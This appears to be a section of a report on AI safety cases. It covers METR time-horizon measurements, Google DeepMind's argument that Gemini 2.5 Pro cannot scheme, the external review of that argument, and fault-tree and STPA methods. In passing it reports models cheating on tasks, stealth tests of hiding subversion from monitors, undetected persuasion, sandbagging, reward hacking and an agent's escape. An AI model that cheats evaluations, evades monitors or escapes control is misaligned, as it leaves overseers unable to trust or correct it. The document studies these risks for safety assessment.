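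The order in which people find tasks difficult often doesn't hold for AI systems. Ord pointed out that people could quickly do some simple spatial tasks that AI systems could not, while AI systems could quickly do calculations that would take people a very long time. Zhou and colleagues described models that solved very hard college-level mathematics but struggled with some basic arithmetic. They also found that knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, whereas reasoning models did better at logic, at picking out relevant information and at understanding what other people believe.

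The gap between checkable work and judgment in METR's November results is a more recent example. Many specific weaknesses from 2025 have probably disappeared, but a system can improve without its abilities becoming more even.

Nguyen and Fithian provide a way to estimate, at least for METR's tasks, how often ranking tasks by human time disagrees with ranking them by difficulty for AI systems. Their rough standard for a useful measure is that human time accounts for about half of the variation in difficulty for AI systems. If it accounts for exactly half, and both quantities follow a bell curve, then in about one pair of tasks in four, the task that takes people longer will be easier for the AI system. METR's software tasks meet the standard overall, so their share may be lower. Where human time predicts difficulty poorly, as it does for video, the share would be closer to one in two, which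 is no better than chance.

Having a quarter of pairs in the wrong order may be tolerable when comparing two models. It's a bigger problem when ruling out every harder route, because an attacker needs only one that the system can carry out. Suppose there are 100 unlisted routes, all harder for people than the listed ones, and there is a 1% chance for each that the system can carry it out. If these chances are independent, there is a 63% chance that the system can carry out at least one.

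People can also fill in for a system's weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system with ability levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, facing a question that demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They would predict failure because the system falls short on the second scale. A user with that ability could supply it and leave the rest to the system. For a listed route to harm, trials of people working with the system would reveal such a combination, but a test of the system alone would not.

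Assessors could improve the rule by identifying the tasks that are easiest for the system and then looking for harmful uses of them. Nguyen and Fithian's method estimates each task's difficulty from the results of all the AI systems that attempted it, so assessors don't have to assume that tasks rank in the same order of difficulty for AI systems as for people. This would direct their search towards more likely gaps, although they would still have to recognise the harm.

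### Shrinking safety margins

Because all these measures are imprecise, a developer needs a wide safety margin between what the system can do and what would be dangerous. Ord's formula gives a rough estimate of how wide. Suppose assessors somehow knew that every route to a certain catastrophe takes at least 80 hours of skilled human work, and that an attacker would make 100 independent attempts. To keep the chance of even one success below 0.1%, each attempt's chance of success would have to be below about 1 in 100,000. The system's horizon could then be no longer than 4.8 hours with a constant failure rate, or about 44 minutes with the Weibull curve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had already passed the 44-minute limit with a horizon of 59 minutes.

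Newer models are far beyond both limits. METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May 2026, and it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had then. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Three months earlier, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as "now nearly saturated", meaning the best models could do almost all of it. When a model succeeds at nearly every task in a test, the results show that it is capable but not how far it is from being able to do something harder.

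The next attempt at a measurement had a different problem. In June 2026 METR reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on some of the tasks. Metavert gives three estimates of its horizon, depending on how METR treated those runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated horizon | Chance of completing an 80-hour plan, at a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11.3 hours | 0.7% |
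| Leave them out | About 71 hours | 46% |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | More than 81% |

METR did not consider any of these estimates robust, and it isn't obvious which one an inability argument should use. An agent that tricks an automatic scorer has not done the work, and the trick may be useless elsewhere. But it has reached the result in a way the test's designers did not intend, and that ability is what makes unlisted routes a concern. A cautious assessor would use the highest estimate, which would leave no margin.

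Margins also shrink from one model to the next. An eightfold margin disappears after three doublings of the time horizon, which would take 21 months at the seven-month doubling time in METR's first paper, or a year at the four-month doubling time that Newsroom America gives. A released model doesn't lose its margin at this rate, because its margin shrinks only through changes such as better scaffolding or further training. But the developer can't reuse the argument for the next model.

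METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that capabilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. It also reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

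Longer tasks allow METR to measure stronger models, but calibrating the tasks takes a lot of skilled work. If four people each attempt a task that takes 160 hours, timing it takes 640 hours. Fifty such tasks would take 32,000 hours, or about 16 years of full-time work for one person. METR can save time by asking experts to estimate how long a task takes, but this makes the scale less certain. METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may not measure a new model until some time after its release, and may skip some models. A developer that wants to rely on a time horizon before releasing a model may therefore have to measure it itself.

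## Can an argument cover routes that no one has listed by what they must have in common?

In a necessary-capability argument, a developer looks for one capability that every route to a harm would need, rather than measuring general ability. If the system lacks that capability, it can't cause the harm by any route, including those no one has listed. For example, if the only way out of a gallery were a guarded door, a thief who couldn't get a painting past the guard couldn't steal it, however clever his plan. The argument would fail if the gallery also had an unlocked window, because the thief could then avoid the guard.

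The argument has two premises. Write N for the claim that every route needs some capability X, and L for the claim that the system lacks X. If both are true, the system can't cause the harm. The probability of harm is therefore at most

P(not N) × P(harm | not N) + P(not L) × P(harm | not L)

Tests of the system mainly provide evidence about the second half of this expression. Suppose there is a 10% chance that some route doesn't need X, and a 5% chance of harm if so. The first half is then 0.5%, and even perfect test results can't bring the limit below that. The first half replaces the unlisted term u, so the developer needs a separate reason to think it is small.

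If X is a more demanding capability, it is easier to show that the system lacks it (L) but harder to show that every route requires it (N). Suppose X is the ability to produce some kind of output. Every route requires that, but every working system can do it, so L is false. If X is instead the ability to impersonate an employee for ten years, assessors could easily show that a system lacks it, but few routes require it, so N is false.

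A route that doesn't need X refutes N, but the tests are still evidence against every route that needs X, including routes nobody has thought of. The developer then has to find out which routes don't need X, which again requires a list.

### Google DeepMind's case about scheming

Scheming means covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming when the company used it internally.

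The first branch of the argument is the claim that a misaligned system would need two capabilities to cause severe harm. One is stealth at the level of the most skilled people, or the ability to act against its overseers' wishes without their noticing. The other is basic situational awareness, or the ability to know and use relevant facts about itself and its deployment. The second branch is the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of the two.

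This structure makes the argument less sensitive to doubts about the tests. If assessors were 90% sure that the model lacked stealth and 90% sure that it lacked situational awareness, and the two doubts were independent, they could be 99% sure that it lacked at least one. If either capability alone were enough for severe harm, the model would have to lack both for the argument to hold, and they could be only 81% sure of that. But the doubts are probably not independent, because a model that deliberately underperformed could fail both sets of tests. DeepMind acknowledged this problem for each set.

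Phuong and colleagues argued that an AI system would need stealth by comparing it with a human employee. Ordinary oversight, they reasoned, has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so an AI system under similar oversight would need similar skill. To support the need for situational awareness, they cited a consensus among experts.

DeepMind then ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model had to do something subversive and hide the evidence. In another, it had to word forbidden content so that a monitoring program would miss it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on both, and it did not reliably pass the situational awareness tests. DeepMind expected the argument to hold for the model's immediate successors for about four months. During that time, the company would presumably be trying to improve its models'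 planning and understanding of other people's beliefs, which make a model more useful but can also make it stealthier.

### What outside reviewers found

In April 2026 six outside reviewers published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Each had spent about one day a week on the review for three months, which adds up to roughly four months of work for one person. They praised DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly and publishing its tests, but they thought the case had important gaps.

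The reviewers worked out their own routes to severe harm and asked which capabilities each needed. In one route, employees gradually hand over so much work to AI that they can no longer tell when something has gone wrong. In another, an employee gives a system far more access than its task requires, and a harmful change passes review. Stealth and situational awareness might make these outcomes more likely, but neither capability is necessary.

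DeepMind could answer that these two routes involve no scheming, but it couldn't say that of a third, in which a misaligned system deliberately weakens the company's safety tools so that a later model can exploit the gaps. The reviewers thought this would probably require situational awareness, but generally not stealth, because AI systems may produce more changes than people can reliably check.

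A system's surroundings can also make up for a capability it lacks. Its instructions or stored notes may tell it where it is running, and software that divides its work into steps can make a harmful sequence look harmless. A system can also cause harm because it misunderstands its situation, as Anthropic's Mythos 5 did when it published a malicious package while believing it was in a simulation. But that harm was far from severe, and the model was not scheming.

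The reviewers also examined DeepMind's evidence that the two capabilities were necessary. One of the two works it cited for situational awareness supports the claim that deliberate scheming needs some awareness, but doesn't establish how much. The other also describes failures that need no such awareness, such as reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its training scores it. For the claim that human oversight prevents severe harm, DeepMind's diagram listed "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph making the comparison with employees.

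That comparison matters because a system needs stealth only if someone is monitoring it. DeepMind's first branch therefore depends on the company's oversight as well as the model's abilities, which makes it partly a control argument. DeepMind listed several ways the comparison could fail. AI systems may act faster than people can follow, have more opportunities to cause harm, or be so good at programming that reviewers can't understand their work. A company may also supervise them less closely than it supervises employees, to save money.

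#### What the tests add

The reviewers judged the test results by asking how much more likely those results would be if the model lacked a capability than if it had it. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only "weak confirmation" of the claim that it lacked such stealth in real deployment. They reached the same two verdicts on situational awareness.

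They gave no probabilities, but invented ones can illustrate the difference. Suppose a model without dangerous stealth would fail the tests 95% of the time, and an assessor is initially 50% confident that the model lacks dangerous stealth. If a dangerously stealthy model would fail only 10% of the time, a failure would raise the assessor's confidence to about 90%. If the tests were so unlike real use that a dangerously stealthy model would fail half the time, a failure would raise that confidence to only about 66%.

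The reviewers had reasons to doubt that the results would carry over to deployment. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests checked whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task, so the set provided much less evidence than eleven independent tests would. Most tests ran in a single session, so they would miss awareness that builds up in a system's memory. The stealth tests had mixed results, and in one of them current models swayed people's decisions between 35% and 56% of the time without being detected.

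The review has its own limits. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's bias towards its own argument. They also held the case to the standard for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one or meant it as research. Some of the gaps they found, such as the lack of a detailed description of the deployment, would matter much less in a research paper.

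Google DeepMind clarified what its main claim meant before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft. Version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, labelled the company's approach to misalignment "exploratory". Version 3.1, issued ten days before the review appeared, includes a "Stealth and Situational Awareness Tracked Capability Level". The company therefore still pairs the two capabilities, and they may well be worth tracking even if some routes need neither.

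### Can an accident refute a claim about sabotage?

The reviewers' main counterexamples were accidents. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, costing the firm more than $460 million. Neither disaster required great skill at concealment. The reviewers thought the important factors were access to a powerful system and the failure of ordinary checks.

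DeepMind's diagram includes the claim that humans under default oversight "cannot cause severe harm". Whether the accidents refute it depends partly on what counts as severe. DeepMind set no threshold, so the reviewers chose their own, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. CrowdStrike's outage meets that threshold, but Knight Capital's loss was less than half that amount. In other work, DeepMind described severe harms as those that "significantly harm humanity", and it could argue that neither accident qualifies. A higher threshold would make its claim easier to defend, but the claim would then cover fewer disasters.

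The accident is relevant to a case about sabotage, although a defender could also object that sabotage differs from an honest mistake. If one faulty change can do this much damage, a saboteur who knew which change to make could submit the same one on purpose, and reviewers would see exactly what they saw in the accident. He would have to hide his intentions only until the change took effect, which is much easier than deceiving colleagues for years.

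But accidents make sabotage look easier than it is, because large companies make so many changes. Suppose one faulty change in 100,000 gets past every check and causes a disaster. Over millions of faulty changes, some disasters are almost certain. A saboteur who submitted ten random faulty changes before someone caught him would have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. He could improve his odds by choosing the changes carefully, but that would take skill. An AI system that writes much of a company's code would have more chances, and its harmful changes might pass for ordinary errors.

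The reviewers also mention the French bank Société Générale, which offers a closer comparison. In January 2008 it lost about €4.9 billion after a trader hid unauthorised bets from his managers. He wanted to make money rather than harm the bank, but he deliberately deceived the people overseeing him. It is hard to say whether this took top human-level stealth, because DeepMind did not define the phrase precisely.

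Together, these cases are strong evidence against the claim that severe harm always requires stealth at the level of top humans. They don't refute the weaker claim that a scheming system needs some ability to avoid notice. DeepMind could rely on that weaker claim instead, but it would have to show that its models lack even modest stealth. That would be difficult because current models can already sway people's decisions undetected.

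DeepMind could instead limit its conclusion to harm through scheming, as much of its paper does. That would make the first premise safer, because scheming is covert by definition and so always takes some stealth. But the company would then need separate arguments for other harms and would have to show that those arguments leave none out, so the problem of completeness would return. The reviewers note that DeepMind's framework left out harms from mistakes, from interactions among several AI systems, and from misuse combined with misalignment.

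### Bottlenecks outside the system

Every route might also have to pass through a bottleneck in the world, such as a material, money, computing power or a form of access. Touzet and colleagues cite work on finding the bottlenecks in cyberattacks where AI could help defenders disrupt attackers most. The same idea could support an argument about unlisted routes, because a person who can't get past a bottleneck shared by every route can't cause the harm, even with an AI system's help.

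An argument based on the physical materials an attacker needs could hold for several generations of models, which is an important advantage over one based on a model's weaknesses. A better planner may be able to hide its intentions, but it still can't make a physical material out of text. The argument would not cover a state that already has the materials, or an attacker who finds a substitute. A new weapon may also need materials that known weapons don't, so a list of controlled materials can have the same gaps as a list of weapons.

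Money is a bottleneck only for expensive routes, and people can steal it, borrow it or receive it as a gift. A system may also avoid the expense, as Mythos 5 did when it couldn't pay for a phone number.

A shortage of computing power limits a system that needs to run thousands of copies of itself or train a successor, but it does little to stop a person who needs one good answer from one copy. Attackers can take over other people's computers, and improved methods reduce the computation a task needs.

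Access is the broadest bottleneck, because a system can act on the world only through some connection. A system with no connection to the internet or to company software can't attack either directly, whether or not anyone has listed the method. But it usually has to talk to people to be useful, and they can act on what it tells them. Anthropic's misconfigured tests also show that a connection may be open when everyone involved believes it is closed. A developer that relies on restricted access is making a control argument, because the safety comes from the restriction.

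### Working backwards from the outcome

Assessors can look for bottlenecks systematically by starting with a harm and working backwards. In fault tree analysis, which Touzet and colleagues recommend adapting for AI, engineers start with an unwanted event and ask what could directly cause it, then ask the same about each cause. They join the causes with AND when all of them must occur and with OR when any one is enough.

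The finished tree shows the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of events that cause the harm. Suppose a harm requires C together with either A or B. The minimal cut sets are

{A, C} and {B, C}

C appears in both minimal cut sets, so preventing C prevents the harm. A capability is necessary if every minimal cut set requires it. If the engineers have overlooked D, which can cause the harm alone, then {D} is a third cut set, C is not necessary, and this one missing branch refutes the argument.

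The top of a tree can be complete by logic alone. For example, if a thousand people die in a disaster, either something harmful reached them or something they needed did not. This division covers every route, but it is too general to suggest a test. Lower branches name particular technologies and actions that assessors can test, but their completeness depends on what the assessors know. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that an AI system may also find a path that is missing from the tree.

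System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, starts from how people and machines control a system. Analysts draw each controller, the commands it gives and the feedback it receives. They then ask when each command could be unsafe. A controller might give a command it shouldn't, fail to give one it should, give one at the wrong time, or stop one too soon or too late.

Touzet and colleagues give the example of an automated filter that approves a disguised request for a dangerous laboratory procedure, with the human override coming too late. Analysts can find this danger without knowing how the user disguised the request, so the analysis would have covered the system that explained bomb-making in Morse code even if nobody had thought of Morse code. It would have shown that the system's answers needed a second check, but not whether that check would work.

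STPA depends on a complete diagram of the controls. To examine DeepMind's case, the external reviewers had to draw their own model of how the company might deploy Gemini. It had 11 components, including memory, tools, monitors and the people who approve the system's work. The reviewers say DeepMind's tests covered only one of the 11, the language model itself.

These approaches cover different gaps in a threat model:

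| What the assessors rely on | Unlisted routes they would catch | Unlisted routes they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The system lacks stealth | Long covert campaigns under close oversight | Quick single actions, harm in the open, honest mistakes |
| The system lacks situational awareness | Plans that depend on knowing how the company oversees it | Harm where people or software supply the information |
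| Scarce materials | New weapons that need the same supplies | Software attacks, persuasion, substitute materials |
| Lack of money | Other expensive projects | Cheap routes, stolen or donated funds |
| Limited computing power | Plans that need many copies or a new model | Harm that needs only a few answers |
| Restricted access | New attacks over a closed connection | Actions by people who follow the system's advice |
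| A fault tree | New combinations of causes already in the tree | Causes that nobody put in the tree |
| STPA | New ways to make a known control fail | Harm that bypasses every control in the diagram |

A developer can combine several of these, so that a route is uncovered only if it avoids them all. Expensive physical projects that take years are likely to meet at least one. A cheap software attack that works within an hour may avoid most of them, so cyberattacks are a hard case for this kind of argument.

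### Conventional and novel attacks

Goemans and colleagues' template divides cyberattacks into conventional ones, which resemble past attacks, and novel ones, which do not. They didn't look for a capability that all cyberattacks share. Their split covers every attack by definition, just as Kaplan and Garrick's scenario for "other" accidents covers every accident not already listed, but the labels "novel" and "other" don't help anyone predict what falls under them.

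The template includes no tests for novel attacks because, as Goemans and colleagues accept, it may not be possible to foresee them. They point out that earlier language models had not led to novel cyberattacks by 2024, and considered it speculative whether later ones would. Their template relies on three kinds of evidence about what the developer will do after release:

- **Monitoring.** The developer watches how people use the system and how attacks are changing more widely, with help from specialist companies, governments and groups that share information about threats.
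- **Revision.** A written policy explains how the developer will update the safety case when monitoring reveals a new risk.
- **Emergency response.** Another procedure explains how the developer will quickly take the system offline if the safety case is failing.

Feakins objects that the template attaches this evidence directly to the claim that the system poses no risk of novel attacks, without an argument connecting them. The objection matters because a monitoring team can be excellent without making novel attacks impossible, so someone has to explain how much its work reduces the risk.

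Such an argument could take a simple form. Write v for the probability that a novel attack would cause unacceptable harm if nobody intervened, d for the chance that monitoring detects it in time, and w for the chance that the developer then responds fast enough to prevent the harm. The remaining probability is

v × (1 − d × w)

If v is 1%, d is 80% and w is 75%, the remaining probability is 0.4%. To reach 0.1%, the developer would have to detect and stop 90% of such attacks, for example by raising both d and w to about 95%. Monitoring could therefore reduce the risk from unlisted routes considerably, but the developer would still need an estimate of v, which the tests of conventional attacks don't provide.

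Goemans and colleagues name two defeaters for this branch, and each concerns one or both of these chances. The first is that an attack may do unacceptable damage before the developer can detect it, decide what to do and withdraw the system. Knight Capital lost its money in 45 minutes. Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest of its models' break-ins. According to California's complaint, OpenAI took two hours to stop a training run after its monitoring had detected an agent's escape.

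Those delays occurred in the companies' own tests, where they controlled the computers. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download may never see how people use their copies and can't take those copies offline. For such a model, w may be close to zero, and the safety case would have to rely on predicting the attacks before release.

The second defeater is that developers have strong incentives not to shut down a model or withdraw it from the market. A developer that does either loses revenue and customers immediately, while much of the benefit goes to people outside the company. Early evidence of a novel attack is also likely to be ambiguous, so a company can find reasons to wait without believing that it is ignoring a danger. Goemans and colleagues expect a full safety case to explain how the developer will handle both defeaters, but they don't work out the details. A developer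 could, for instance, specify in advance what evidence would trigger a shutdown and give someone outside the product team the power to order it.

Even with such measures, this branch would not be an inability argument. According to Goemans and colleagues, inability has to hold "even absent any safeguards", and monitoring and emergency shutdown are safeguards. The system might be fully capable of a novel attack, and safety would then depend on whether the developer notices and acts in time. The branch is closer to a control argument, although control usually means restrictions that prevent the harm, while a response after release may only limit it.

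The evidence for this branch should therefore come from tests of the developer as well as the model. A team could stage a harmless attack of an unfamiliar kind without warning the monitoring staff, then measure how long the staff take to notice it and how long the developer takes to switch the system off. That would give some evidence about d and w, at least for attacks that the team can invent.
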